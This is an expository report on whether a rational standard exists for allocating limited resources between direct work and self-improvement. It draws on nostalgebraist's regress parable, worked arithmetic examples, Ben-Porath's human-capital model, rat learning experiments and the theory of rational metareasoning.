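# Is there a rational standard for investing in self-improvement?

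## The question and what an answer would have to do

An agent with limited resources can use them to do its work or to get better at it, and it usually doesn't know in advance how much it will gain by trying to improve. A firm setting a research budget faces this problem, as does a programmer who stops for a week to build a tool that might speed up the rest of the year's work. The problem belongs to the study of bounded rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced the term when he proposed replacing the all-knowing, all-calculating agent of economic theory with one whose behavior fits the information and computing power it has.

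Simon had met the question in business. After the Second World War, several large American corporations let academic economists observe their offices. As Simon recalled in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), the economists found that managers didn't need to be told to set marginal cost equal to marginal revenue. The managers wanted to know how to measure what an extra dollar of research and development brings in and, if nobody could measure it, what a reasonable procedure for setting the budget would be.

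The *next unit* is the next hour, joule or dollar that an agent can spend. *Direct work* is spending that pursues the agent's goals without changing how well it will pursue them later. *Self-improvement* is spending meant to improve the agent's later work or decisions, or to reduce the resources they take. It includes getting better at improving, so it can have many levels. The agent's *allocation policy* is how it divides resources between direct work and self-improvement at every level. The question is whether there is a definite account of how to make that division that the agent can use when it chooses, or whether the most anyone can say is that some agents' choices seem to have worked.

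### The parable and the boundary

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist posed the question in this general form in a 2019 post, "Embedded self-justification, or something like that". The post opens with a parable in three parts. An agent spends much of its budget on one computation, and the running time of its best algorithm grows as N^n, where N is the size of the problem. The agent moves some resources from running the algorithm to looking for a better one, and almost immediately finds one that grows as N^(n−1). When N is 1,000, the new algorithm is roughly a thousand times faster, ignoring constant factors, and every later decision benefits. The investment seems clearly right. nostalgebraist then asks: "Could you have anticipated this beforehand? Could you have acted on that knowledge?"

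In the second part, the agent has a procedure for deciding when to spend on research. The procedure also uses resources, so the agent looks for a better one and again finds it quickly. In the third part, the agent is several levels further up, working on procedures for improving procedures for improving procedures. It hasn't physically moved for a very long time, and "a dumb and fast predator" eats it. The same two questions follow each part. Nothing in the story shows when adding another level became a mistake, and if "this worked last time" was a good enough reason for the second step, it is hard to see why it wasn't for the later ones.

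nostalgebraist explains the trouble by dividing an agent's picture of things into an interior and a *boundary*. The interior holds whatever the agent treats as open to scrutiny, including the procedures that it chose by comparing them with others. The boundary holds the procedures that it uses without having tested them against alternatives. Take a business that reviews its projects and also reviews its way of reviewing them. Its project reviews are in the interior, but its method for reviewing reviews is in the boundary. The business could test that method too, and would then be relying on an untested test. Each further level also takes resources that the levels below could have used, so at some point the agent has to stop.

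An agent might spend a second looking for a faster algorithm because its budgeting procedure called for it. It trusts the procedure because the procedure did better than its rivals in a comparison, but it ran that comparison by some further method, which also needs justifying. After a few such steps, the agent can only say that it is doing the best it can. This is the *regress problem*, which has its own literature: choosing how to decide is itself a decision. The regress could end in a simple enough world. A gambler who knew for certain that the world was a row of slot machines might compute the best schedule for trying them and then follow it. Real agents can't hold a perfect model of a world that contains them, let alone run one fast enough to be useful, so the part of their thinking that governs the rest is also the crudest and least examined.

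In the discussion under the post, one reader split the boundary into floors and ceilings. Floors are foundations, such as a Bayesian framework or a set of axioms. Ceilings are fast heuristics that decide which line of thought to follow, at the level where the agent no longer thinks about how to think. nostalgebraist accepted the split and was mainly interested in ceilings as they exist in real agents. Elsewhere in the discussion, nostalgebraist described the case as an ordinary one, in which an agent shifts some resources from one of its activities to thinking about how to do that activity better. So the worry is about quick habits of allocating resources that the agent has never had time to check, more than about whether logic can be used to justify itself.

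Near the end of the post, nostalgebraist asks what "is really known about the best way to spend the next unit of resources" by those who do the spending, and not merely by an outside judge. That restriction makes the question much harder. Perhaps all anyone can say in general is that agents can do better or worse, and could probably do better than they do now. In that case, nostalgebraist wonders what standard of rationality remains outside toy models. The question can be stated without the related puzzle that led to the post, about assessing agents as strong as the assessor or stronger, and without the rules some readers offered in response, whose performance can be guaranteed in advance.

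### An agent with 1,000 hours

A small numerical case makes it easier to see what the question demands. An agent has 1,000 hours and a supply of tasks that take an hour each. It can start at once and complete 1,000 of them. Or it can first spend 100 hours searching for a method that would halve the time per task. If the search fails, 900 hours remain and the agent completes 900 tasks. If it succeeds, the same 900 hours yield 1,800. Writing p for the chance of success, the expected number of tasks with the search is

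(1 − p) × 900 + p × 1,800 = 900 + 900p.

This is more than 1,000 only if p exceeds 1/9, or about 11 percent. This simplified case assumes that every task is worth the same, that the search either succeeds or fails completely at hour 100, and that the agent cares only about the expected number of completed tasks.

One reader of the post suggested that a better algorithm makes up for the time spent finding it after some definite period, and that this break-even point can be worked out without appealing to anything in the boundary. The arithmetic is right: after a successful search the agent completes two tasks an hour from hour 100 onward, and at hour 200 it draws level with a twin who never searched. But this gives only the value of a successful search. At hour zero the agent has to decide without knowing whether there is a better method to find, so the decision depends on p.

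### Judging before or after, from inside or outside

Suppose the agent searches when p is 0.05. It can expect to complete 945 tasks, 55 fewer than if it started at once, but it gets lucky and completes 1,800. Another agent searches when p is 0.5 and can expect to complete 1,350, but its search fails and it completes 900. The first agent made a bad bet and the second a good one, although the first completed twice as many tasks. If a hundred agents took the first bet independently, about five would complete 1,800 tasks and could present their success as a case for investing in yourself. On average, the hundred together would complete 94,500 tasks, compared with 100,000 if they had all started at once.

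A *forward-looking standard* tests a decision using only what the agent had available when it decided. It differs from *after-the-fact success*, which can come from luck as well as judgment. Decision analysts regard this distinction as elementary. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who held that a decision is a bet and that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

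Another contrast is between who judges the choice. From the *inside standpoint*, the agent judges its choice with its own limited resources. From the *outside standpoint*, an observer who knows more or can compute more judges it. Baron and Hershey sort information into what only the decision maker has, what only the judge has, and what both have. Usually only the judge knows the outcome, but a judge can have other advantages. Suppose the agent keeps long records of earlier searches. With its limited computing power, the only estimate it can make from them puts p at 0.08, so it expects 972 tasks from searching and declines. An observer with the same records and a much faster computer works out that they support a p of 0.3, which gives 1,170 tasks. The observer can therefore judge that declining was a mistake before anyone has searched. This judgment is forward-looking, but it comes from the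 outside standpoint and was no use to the agent.

People easily run the two contrasts together, I suspect because they coincide for an observer who knows everything.

Chance events aside, whether a particular 100-hour search will find a faster algorithm is usually settled before the search begins. For an all-knowing observer, the probability of success, p, is therefore 0 or 1, and the verdict on the search is the same before and after. Anyone else can reach a different verdict afterward. In *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*, Simon (1978) made this difference in standpoint central to the study of complex decisions, contrasting the world as God or some other omniscient observer sees it with the world as the actors perceive it.

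Simon's own two terms match neither contrast. Behavior is *substantively rational* when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and *procedurally rational* when it results from appropriate deliberation. Which adequate diet is cheapest, given food prices and nutritional requirements, is a question of substantive rationality, and the answer depends on the agent only through its goals. How to find that diet with an acceptable amount of computing is a question of procedural rationality, and Simon notes that an omniscient being would never face it. Luck plays no part in the diet problem, but it does in another of his examples, where a producer's substantively rational output is the one that suits the actual price, which the producer could not have predicted. The substantive standard in that example is both outside and after the fact.

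nostalgebraist's question asks for procedural rationality. Simon's definition doesn't settle it, though, because the word "appropriate" leaves open how much deliberation, and of what kind, the agent should pay for.

### Five conditions on an answer

None of these authors lists what a satisfactory answer would have to do. The five conditions below are this report's own, and a reader could reasonably want to weaken one or more of them.

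1. The agent can use it beforehand. An answer has to work with what the agent has at hour zero, which excludes the number of tasks it turns out to complete.

2. It charges for its own cost. Estimating p takes time. An agent that spends 20 hours on the estimate and then decides against searching completes 980 tasks, 20 fewer than one that never raised the question. An agent that spends all 1,000 hours choosing how to choose completes none, which is the predator's case in numbers. The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that rules of rational behavior are costly in time and effort, so that real agents have an interest in keeping those costs down.

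3. It fits inside the agent. Some calculations are beyond an agent whatever it is willing to pay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak: a full consistency check on just 140 logically independent beliefs involves about 1.4 × 10^42 combinations, which would occupy an extremely fast supercomputer for 20 billion years.

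4. It rules some policies out. "Do the best you can" forbids nothing. The inequality p > 1/9 forbids nothing either if the agent may put in whatever value of p suits the choice it already favors.

5. It rests on more than "it worked". A good record can be evidence, but the agent then needs some reason to think that the record bears on the next case. Baron and Hershey remark that commissions of inquiry don't usually look into policies that turned out well. A writer in Amstat News (2026), the magazine of the American Statistical Association, thinks that they should get the same audit as failures, because a good result from a shaky process invites people to repeat the process.

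The third condition is probably the most open to dispute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some philosophers set the standard by what an ideal agent would do, then judge real agents by how close they come. This view has some merit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peano's axioms are the standard for a child's arithmetic, though they don't show how to teach it. A standard for allocation policies could likewise be correct but far too large for any agent to apply, and an outside observer might still find it useful.

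But nostalgebraist asked what the spender knows, and the spender can't know something through a theory it has no room for. In the discussion under the post, nostalgebraist added that if every use of a quick heuristic needs a slow justification afterward, unjustified uses pile up faster than the agent can justify them, because it uses quick heuristics all the time. A helpful theory would have to reduce to rules that the agent can apply about as quickly as it makes the decisions they guide.

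The conditions also conflict with each other. A fixed rule, such as spending a tenth of all resources on self-improvement, does well on the first four. The agent can apply it at hour zero with almost no effort, it can be stated in a sentence, and it forbids the climb that ends with the predator. But it also requires the 100-hour search whatever p is, even at 0.05, and there is no reason to choose a tenth except perhaps that it did well somewhere. A complete calculation over every possible search and all its consequences would supply the missing reasons, but it would take far longer than the agent's 1,000 hours.

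## Dividing time between work and improvement when the returns are known

In the running example, the agent knows only the odds that its search will succeed. Suppose instead that it knows exactly how much each hour of self-improvement will help. It can then find the best way to divide its time between work and self-improvement with one line of calculus.

Let T be the agent's total hours, x the hours it spends on improvement, and q(x) the number of tasks it can complete per hour after x hours of improvement. The agent does best to finish improving before it starts work, because a gain made at hour 50 speeds up more of its work than the same gain made at hour 500. It then works for T − x hours and completes

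(T − x) × q(x)

tasks. Another hour of improvement raises the agent's rate by about q′(x), the slope of the curve at that point, and so adds about (T − x)q′(x) tasks over the remaining hours. It costs one hour of work, or q(x) tasks. If each hour of improvement helps less than the one before, the agent should continue until the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

(T − x)q′(x) = q(x).

If T = 1,000 and q(x) = 1 + √x/10, the agent starts at one task an hour, and 100 hours of improvement double its rate, as a successful search does in the running example. After those 100 hours, one more hour of improvement would add about 4.5 tasks through faster work but lose the 2 tasks the agent could have done in that hour, so it should continue. After 400 hours, one more would add 1.5 tasks and lose 3, so the agent should have stopped sooner. The gain and loss are equal when 3s² + 20s − 1,000 = 0,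 where s = √x, which gives an x of about 232 hours. The agent then works for 768 hours at about 2.52 tasks an hour and completes about 1,938 tasks.

The peak is fairly flat. An agent that spends either 150 or 330 hours on improvement still completes about 1,890 tasks, less than 3 percent below the maximum. So an agent that has the right curve needs only rough arithmetic.

The rule can also be applied one hour at a time. An hour of improvement is worthwhile if it raises the agent's rate by a larger fraction than 1 divided by the number of hours that remain for work afterward. With 100 hours left, spending one on improvement leaves 99, so the rate has to rise by slightly more than 1 percent. With 10 hours left, it has to rise by about 11 percent. The 1/9 threshold for p in the running example comes from the same rule, applied to a block of 100 hours that leaves 900 for work.

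The same calculation applies to getting better at improving. Suppose the agent can first take a 20-hour course that makes every later hour of improvement count as two, so that q(x) becomes 1 + √(2x)/10. Its best plan is then to spend about 252 of the remaining 980 hours on improvement and the rest on work. This yields about 2,362 tasks, over 400 more than it could complete without the course. The course would be worth taking at any length up to about 154 hours. The agent could assess a course on how to choose courses in the same way. Because every level uses up hours and only completed tasks count, an agent with this information would not keep climbing until the predator in nostalgebraist's parable arrived.

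### Why investment falls as the horizon shortens

For the same curve, the best amount of improvement depends heavily on T.

| Total hours | Hours on improvement | Share of total | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2% | 10.2 |
| 100 | 11 | 11% | 119 |
| 1,000 | 232 | 23% | 1,938 |
| 10,000 | 2,970 | 30% | about 45,300 |

The share of time the agent should spend on self-improvement approaches one third as its total time, T, grows. A fixed rule of spending a tenth would be optimal for this agent only if T were about 82 hours.

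Economists know this effect from the study of education and earnings. Ben-Porath (1967), in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings*, modeled a person who divides each period between earning money and adding to their human capital, the stock of skill that determines what they can earn. The value at time t of one more unit of skill is

P(t) = [a/(r + δ)] × [1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))].

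Here, a is what a unit of skill earns per year, r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which skill deteriorates, and T is the end of the person's working life. As r and δ approach zero, the formula approaches a(T − t), the unit's yearly earnings times the years left. This has the same form as the gain in the marginal rule. If r + δ is 5 percent, a unit of skill is worth about 17 years of its earnings to someone with 40 years left and about 8 to someone with 10. With one year left it is worth slightly less than one year's earnings, and at T it is worth nothing.

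Each year the person adds skill until the cost of another unit equals this value. In the basic model, the cost of producing skill depends on how much the person tries to produce at once and not on age. Because the value falls every year and the cost schedule does not change, the person invests less each year. With an infinite horizon, the value would never fall and investment would settle at a constant rate.

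A person in this model may start by learning full-time and earning nothing, as students do, but then mixes learning with work for years. The agent with 1,000 hours does all its improving first. They differ because, in this model, learning faster raises the cost of each unit of skill. If the sixth hour of study in a day teaches much less than the first, it makes sense to study for part of the day and work for the rest. Ben-Porath shows that if each unit cost the same, people would also do nothing but learn and then nothing but work, which he notes is not how real lives look.

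In one variant, however, investment can rise for a time because skill improves a person's ability to learn by more than it raises the earnings they give up while learning. Diminishing returns and the approaching end later bring investment down.

The horizon T is the amount of work still to come, which can differ from the length of a life. An agent that will last twice as long without doing any more work has no extra reason to improve at that work. Hazan (2007), in *Longevity and Lifetime Labor Input*, added leisure to Ben-Porath's model and derived a condition on lifetime labor that must hold if longer lives are to raise investment in the way the model suggests. The condition fails for American men born between 1840 and 1970, which shows how easily one can measure the wrong T. The failure is evidence against a popular use of the model to explain history, but it doesn't affect the marginal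 rule, which concerns what an agent should do given its T.

### When the first hours return almost nothing

The marginal rule works smoothly when every hour of improvement helps less than the last, but many skills don't develop that way. Someone learning a language may study for weeks before they can follow a conversation, then progress quickly, then slow down again. A graph of their ability over time is S-shaped.

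Son and Sethi (2006), in *Metacognitive Control and Optimal Learning*, worked out how a student should divide limited study time among several items, given the shape of the curve. Psychologists had proposed one model in which students turn first to the material they find hardest and another in which they favor material they have nearly learned. Son and Sethi found that the best strategy depends on the curve and on how much time there is. If returns diminish from the start, the student should give more time to the items they know least, because an hour of study adds the most there. If the curve is logistic (S-shaped), the best division changes with the available time in complicated ways. For instance, a student might do best to spend the night before an exam finishing a chapter they half know and ignore one they have never opened, but with a month to go, they might do better to start with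 the unopened chapter.

The same thing can happen to the agent with 1,000 hours. Let its rate be

q(x) = 1 + 2/(1 + e^(−(x − 100)/10)),

which starts at almost exactly 1, passes 2 at hour 100 and levels off near 3. The first hour of improvement adds about a hundredth of a task over the rest of the agent's time and costs a whole one. An agent that compares gain and cost one hour at a time will therefore never start. In fact, each hour costs more than it returns until about hour 48, and an agent that gave up at hour 50 would complete about 963 tasks, fewer than if it had never tried. But an agent that continues to about hour 140 completes about 2,549.

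The equation (T − x)q′(x) = q(x) holds twice on this curve, near hour 48 and near hour 140. Switching from improvement to work at hour 48 produces less total output than switching at any other time for many hours before or after, while switching at hour 140 produces the most. To tell these apart, and to check that improving at all beats starting work at once, the agent has to compare the total output of whole plans. With this curve, improvement isn't worth starting if T is below about 185 hours. Just above that, the best amount of improvement jumps from zero to about 112 hours, and no amount in between is best for any T.

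This complicates nostalgebraist's question about the next unit of resources, because the next hour can be the wrong unit to evaluate. In the running example, which is an extreme case, the first 99 hours of the search achieve nothing by themselves, even when the search is bound to succeed. An agent can evaluate all 100 hours together, but comparing whole plans requires knowing the curve far beyond anything it has experienced. To compare one hour at a time, it needs only the slope at its present position, which it might be able to measure from its recent progress. After 40 hours without progress, an agent that doesn't know the curve can't tell whether it is in the flat early part of an S-curve or will never make progress.

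### An experiment with rats

Animals often have to improve at a task while doing it, and going more slowly can help them learn. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* (Masís, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether rats give up reward now to learn faster. In the main experiment, 26 rats learned to tell two kinds of visual object apart. A rat licked a central port to make an object appear on a screen, then licked a port to the left or right to classify it. A correct answer earned water, and a wrong one led to a timeout. The rats chose how long to look before answering.

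A rat that can't yet tell the objects apart is right about half the time however long it looks, so it would get the most water per minute by guessing quickly. The rats instead started slowly and sped up as they became more accurate. At the beginning, one representative rat gave up more than 20 percent of the reward rate it could have had, and the average over all 26 rats showed the same pattern. By the end of training, about 15 of the rats were earning over 99 percent of the reward rate the researchers estimated was possible for them.

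To explain this behavior, Masís and colleagues built on the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and triggers a response. A higher threshold means slower and more accurate answers. They added learning, so that the quality of the evidence improves with feedback, and improves faster when the animal has looked for longer. Let D be the time a rat spends deciding and W the rest of the time each trial takes. Early in training,

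learning speed is proportional to D/(D + W), and reward rate is about ½/(D + W).

Suppose W is 4 seconds. A rat that takes 4 seconds to decide instead of 1 learns two and a half times as fast, but its reward rate falls by 37.5 percent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long the rat will keep doing the task and how good it can become, which correspond to T and q.

The slow start alone doesn't show that looking longer causes faster learning. So the researchers randomly assigned 7 of 12 trained rats to respond more slowly than their own average and the other 5 to respond faster, and gave them all a new pair of objects. The slow group's accuracy rose faster. Its reward rate was lower at first but overtook the fast group's about halfway through the experiment. The slow group also tended to collect more reward in total, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the difference in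 learning, and both groups were small. *Answering hastily retards learning* (Yawata, Makino and Ikegaya, 2018) had already found a similar pattern, though only as a correlation, in 22 rats on a different task, where the animals that responded faster took more sessions to learn.

Another experiment tested whether rats slow down only when there is something to learn. Sixteen rats saw new visible objects, and eight saw transparent or nearly transparent ones that they couldn't tell apart. The rats with visible objects slowed down for many sessions and then returned to their usual speed. The others slowed down in the first half of the first session, then responded faster than they had before the change. This counts against two simpler explanations. If rats slow down whenever they make mistakes, the second group should have stayed slow, since it was wrong about half the time throughout. If they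 slow down for anything new, the two groups should have behaved alike.

The researchers used the drift-diffusion model to infer how well a rat could see the difference between the objects from its speed and accuracy, so their conclusions about learning depend partly on that model. They also tested only one visual task.

In simulations, Masís and colleagues compared several policies for setting the threshold. A greedy policy, which always maximized the current reward rate, learned slowly and earned the least in total. The best policy started with extremely slow responses, but computing it required knowing in advance how long the task would last and how good the learner could become. No rat could have known either, and Masís and colleagues call this policy a reference point that no animal could follow. Two much simpler policies earned 99 percent as much as the best one. One kept the threshold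 constant, and the other started it high and then lowered it toward the greedy level.

That result is encouraging for an agent with limited knowledge, and it may be partly due to a flat peak like the one in the worked example. But the figure comes from a simulation with settings fitted to this task, and the paper notes that a fixed high threshold could look good only because it suited those settings. With transparent objects, that threshold would waste time in every trial. The rats' behavior fits the falling threshold better, because they began as if a new task were probably learnable, then changed course when it wasn't. The paper suggests that rats may form such expectations from earlier tasks, but in the model the high starting threshold is assumed.

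People seem to form expectations of this kind too. *Learning expectations shape initial cognitive control allocation* (Masís, Musslick and Cohen, 2024) analyzed results from 159 of the 197 people recruited online. Participants first spent 200 trials judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. In the next block the dots had no common direction, so the time people took over the first 25 trials reflected how long they were willing to look for one. People who had started the first block with more skill, or improved faster during it, took longer. The model also predicted that learning speed would have a smaller effect on people with more initial skill. Estimates of participants' thresholds supported this, but their decision times showed only a trend. The study measured skill and learning speed but didn't assign them, so some other trait, such as conscientiousness, could explain part of the link.

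### Spreading effort over a period of learning

Rats in these experiments control one thing, how long they look. A learner may also be able to decide how hard to try at each moment and which parts of a task to work on. Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023), in *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, asked how a learner should make these choices if it wants the best total performance over the whole learning period. They write the total as

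V = ∫₀ᵀ γ^t [ηP(t) − C(g(t))] dt.

P(t) is performance at time t, η converts performance into reward, g(t) is the effort the learner applies, and C is the cost of that effort. The discount factor γ is at most 1, and later performance counts more as γ gets closer to 1. The learner incurs C immediately, but effort also changes how fast the learner improves and so affects performance at every later moment.

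The best schedule is hard to compute for most neural networks, because changing the effort at one moment changes all the learning that follows. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore worked mainly with linear networks, whose average course of learning they could calculate from equations. They started with a trial schedule of effort, calculated the resulting learning and V, adjusted the schedule to raise V, and repeated the process.

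In the simplest case, a single artificial neuron, the learner does best by putting in the most effort at the start and then tapering off. Performance net of effort is lower at first and higher later. The learner should put in more effort when the future counts for more, and less when the data are noisier, since effort cannot remove the noise. These results agree with Ben-Porath's analysis, though the setting is very different.

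The researchers also varied how much a network engaged with each of three tasks, each of which was to tell apart two handwritten digits. The best plan began with the easiest pair, 0 and 1, then moved on to 7 and 1 and finally to 8 and 9. It kept some effort on the earlier tasks, possibly because the network would otherwise have forgotten them. When the network had to learn all ten digits, the best plan was again to concentrate on the easier ones early, then give the harder ones a lower but longer-lasting share of effort.

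Short-sightedness hurt performance here as well. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues studied model-agnostic meta-learning, which chooses a network's starting settings so that it will learn new tasks quickly. The standard version, as they describe it, judges those settings by performance after a single step of learning. Looking several steps ahead could do substantially better, partly by accepting worse performance at the beginning. An agent that looks only one hour ahead on an S-shaped curve makes a similar mistake.

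In another experiment, the network switched between two tasks every 1,800 time steps. The best schedule began preparing for each switch in advance, which was possible only because the optimization included the whole timetable. The procedure also finds the best effort for each moment by calculating a course of learning that the real learner hasn't yet gone through. V includes the cost of effort but not the cost of computing the schedule. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance*, Njaradi, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation for a related problem by deriving an explicit formula for the best learning rate when learning is costly. The formula is closed-loop, meaning that the rate responds to feedback as learning proceeds.

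### What the agent has to know

An agent that knows q and T therefore has a definite standard for dividing its hours. The agent can apply the standard before it acts, the standard rules out nearly every division, and the reason for following it does not depend on past success. If the agent completes fewer tasks than it could have, an observer can identify the hour at which it went wrong.

An agent that follows the standard perfectly can still do worse than if it had never tried to improve, if its inputs are wrong. Suppose the agent expects 1,000 hours and spends 232 of them on improvement, but something stops it at hour 300. It has completed about 172 tasks. It would have completed 300 without any improvement, and about 427 if it had known the true horizon and spent 52 hours on improvement. Or suppose it has all 1,000 hours but improves only a tenth as much as it expected, so that q(x) is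 really 1 + √x/100. After the same 232 hours of improvement, it completes about 885 tasks, 115 fewer than if it had started work at once.

Some rules for dividing resources don't need a known horizon, but they offer guarantees instead of forecasts. An agent searching for a discovery it can't yet describe may have no curve to put into the formula. Working out q from records or a trial period, when that is possible, would also take time that the formula doesn't count.

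## Pricing a piece of thinking before doing it

An agent that doesn't know how much an improvement will help can often find out more before committing to it. Finding out takes time, so the agent has to decide whether to think more without knowing what that will reveal. Rational metareasoning is the theory of this decision. It treats a computation as an action that the agent should perform only if the expected benefit outweighs the time it takes.

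The idea goes back at least to I. J. Good. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman explain in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) that in 1952 Good distinguished Type I rationality, which follows decision theory however much time and effort the reasoning takes, from Type II rationality, which takes that time and effort into account. In 1968 he proposed using the idea to control a chess program's search. Computer scientists, notably Eric Horvitz, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, developed it into a general theory in the late 1980s.

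The central quantity is the *value of computation*, which is how much a piece of thinking is expected to improve a decision, minus the value of the resources it uses. Suppose an agent must choose between option A, which is worth 10, and option B, which is equally likely to be worth 0 or 18. B is worth 9 on average, so without thinking further the agent should take A. But it can find out what B is worth by using resources worth 2. Half the time it will learn that B is worth 18 and switch, and otherwise it will keep A, so its expected result is (18 + 10)/2 = 14. This is 4 more than it would get by taking A without checking, so after subtracting the 2 for resources, the value of the computation is 2.

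The check is useful only because it might change the agent's choice. If B could be worth only 0 or 9, the agent would be just as uncertain about B, but the check would be worthless because the agent would make the same choice either way.

The agent with 1,000 hours can use the same method to decide whether to study p, the chance that its 100-hour search will succeed. Suppose it thinks p is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and 20 hours of study would show which. The average is 0.10, just below the 1/9 threshold, so without studying, the agent would skip the search and complete 1,000 tasks. If it studies first, it will search only if p is 0.18, and it can expect to complete about 1,009 tasks. If the possibilities were 0.05 and 0.15, the average would be the same, but studying would reduce the expected total to 996. The agent therefore needs to consider how much studying could change its estimate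 of p, as well as the current estimate.

Horvitz and colleagues applied this reasoning to a hypothetical 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. A program must advise whether to put her on a ventilator. Using one unnecessarily may lead to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. If she is in respiratory failure and goes untreated, her heart may stop. The program estimates the probability of respiratory failure from a large network of medical facts, and calculating it exactly may take too long.

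Suppose the ventilator is the better choice whenever that probability is above 30 percent, and the current estimate is 45 percent. If finishing the calculation could only give an answer between 35 and 60 percent, the program should recommend the ventilator now. If the answer might be 10 percent, it could be worth continuing, but every minute of delay makes treatment less useful if she needs it. To weigh the benefit of continuing against the harm of delay, the program needs some idea of how its estimate is likely to change. Horvitz and colleagues proposed basing this on partial knowledge of how such calculations usually progress, which the program could refine with experience.

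### Where looking one step ahead fails

The simplest way to use the value of computation is to evaluate each possible computation as if it were the last one before acting. This sometimes leads the agent to act when it should think more.

Suppose A is worth 12 and B is the sum of two unknown parts, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 8. Checking either part subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. B is worth 8 on average, so the agent initially prefers A. Checking one part lowers B's average to 4 if the part is worth 0, or raises it to 12, which equals A, if the part is worth 8. No single check can improve the choice, so an agent looking one step ahead concludes that it would lose 0.2 for no benefit, and takes A.

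But suppose the agent plans to check the second part whenever the first turns out to be worth 8. A quarter of the time, both parts will be worth 8, and the agent will take B for 16 instead of A for 12, which adds 1 to its expected result. It always makes the first check but makes the second only half the time, so checking subtracts 0.3 on average. The plan's net gain is therefore 0.7. Committing to both checks in advance would gain only 0.6, because the agent would sometimes make the second check when it could no longer change the choice.

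Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, called this shortcut the single-step assumption and showed that it doesn't hold in general. They still used it in a program for the board game Othello, which chose what to examine next by estimated value. The program soundly beat a standard search method that judged positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, by Lin, Kolobov and colleagues (2015), also reports good results from algorithms that consider only the current opportunity to think.

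So the shortcut can work well, though it may lead an agent to stop thinking too early. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that whenever looking one step ahead favors more thinking, the best policy also thinks more, though perhaps about something else. An agent can therefore trust the shortcut when it favors continuing.

An agent that compared one hour at a time had the same trouble with the S-shaped curve in the previous section. Looking one step ahead is enough if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before.

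### Planning a whole course of thinking

To avoid stopping too early, the agent can evaluate whole plans for thinking. Hay and colleagues represent the problem as a *metalevel Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process is a model of repeated choice, in which each action leads to a new state with some probability and may bring a reward. In the metalevel version, the state is what the agent has learned from its computations so far. Its possible actions are to perform another computation or to stop. Each computation costs c, and when the agent stops, it receives the expected value of the option that then looks best. A plan for thinking is therefore worth

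E[max μᵢ − cN],

where μᵢ is the expected value of option i when the agent stops, and N is the number of computations it has performed.

The agent can solve a small problem of this kind by working backward. In the example with two unknown parts, if the first turns out to be worth 8, checking the second is worth half of 4, minus 0.2 for the check, or 1.8. The agent has an even chance of reaching that point, so the first check is worth half of 1.8, minus 0.2, or 0.7.

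Hay and colleagues also proved that the best plan's expected number of computations is at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, knowing everything about B is worth 1 and each check costs 0.2, so the best plan can average at most five checks. It averages one and a half.

That limit applies to the average, and a particular run of thinking can go on much longer. Suppose the agent is comparing an option that succeeds half the time with another that succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, and it doesn't know which. It can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation slightly reduces its total utility. A simulated success followed by a simulated failure leaves its beliefs unchanged. If another simulation was worthwhile before, it still is, because the agent can't recover the utility it has already lost.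 Very long runs are extremely unlikely, but under the best policy the agent can occasionally lose more utility to simulation than the decision was worth. An observer who saw only such a run might wrongly conclude that the agent had a bad rule for stopping.

An agent can't always choose its next computation by scoring each one separately and performing the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues showed that the value of examining one option can depend on what else is available. In their example, one option is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and another is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Examining either one subtracts 0.2 from the value the agent ends up with. If the agent has no good fallback, it should examine the first option. Examining the second alone can't change its choice, since even 0.25 is better than the first option's average of zero. But if the agent also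 has a third option that is certain to be worth 1, it should start by examining the second.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

In small examples, the agent can compare every plan, but this soon becomes impractical as the number of possible computations grows. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm proved that several simple versions of the problem are computationally hard.

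In one version, an agent divides a fixed amount of thinking time among several problems and knows exactly how much each hour will help. Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. With five hours to compute, it does best to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5 units of cost. With one more hour, it should drop both cities and spend all six hours on the third, which saves 4.

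Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this problem is NP-complete. Every known method that solves all cases of an NP-complete problem takes time that grows explosively with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists think this is unavoidable. The problem becomes easy if every curve shows diminishing returns throughout. But Conitzer and Sandholm note that many algorithms have a setup phase that yields no improvement, and some start improving again after they switch methods. Unlike the previous section's agent, which had only one curve to consider, an agent with many possible improvements, some of them slow to start, might run out of time before finding the best division, even if it knew the returns exactly.

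Uncertainty adds other difficulties. Conitzer and Sandholm considered an agent that must decide which of several options to examine before choosing one. They proved that finding the best first step is NP-hard, even if examining an option takes a single step and reveals its value to be either −1 or 1.

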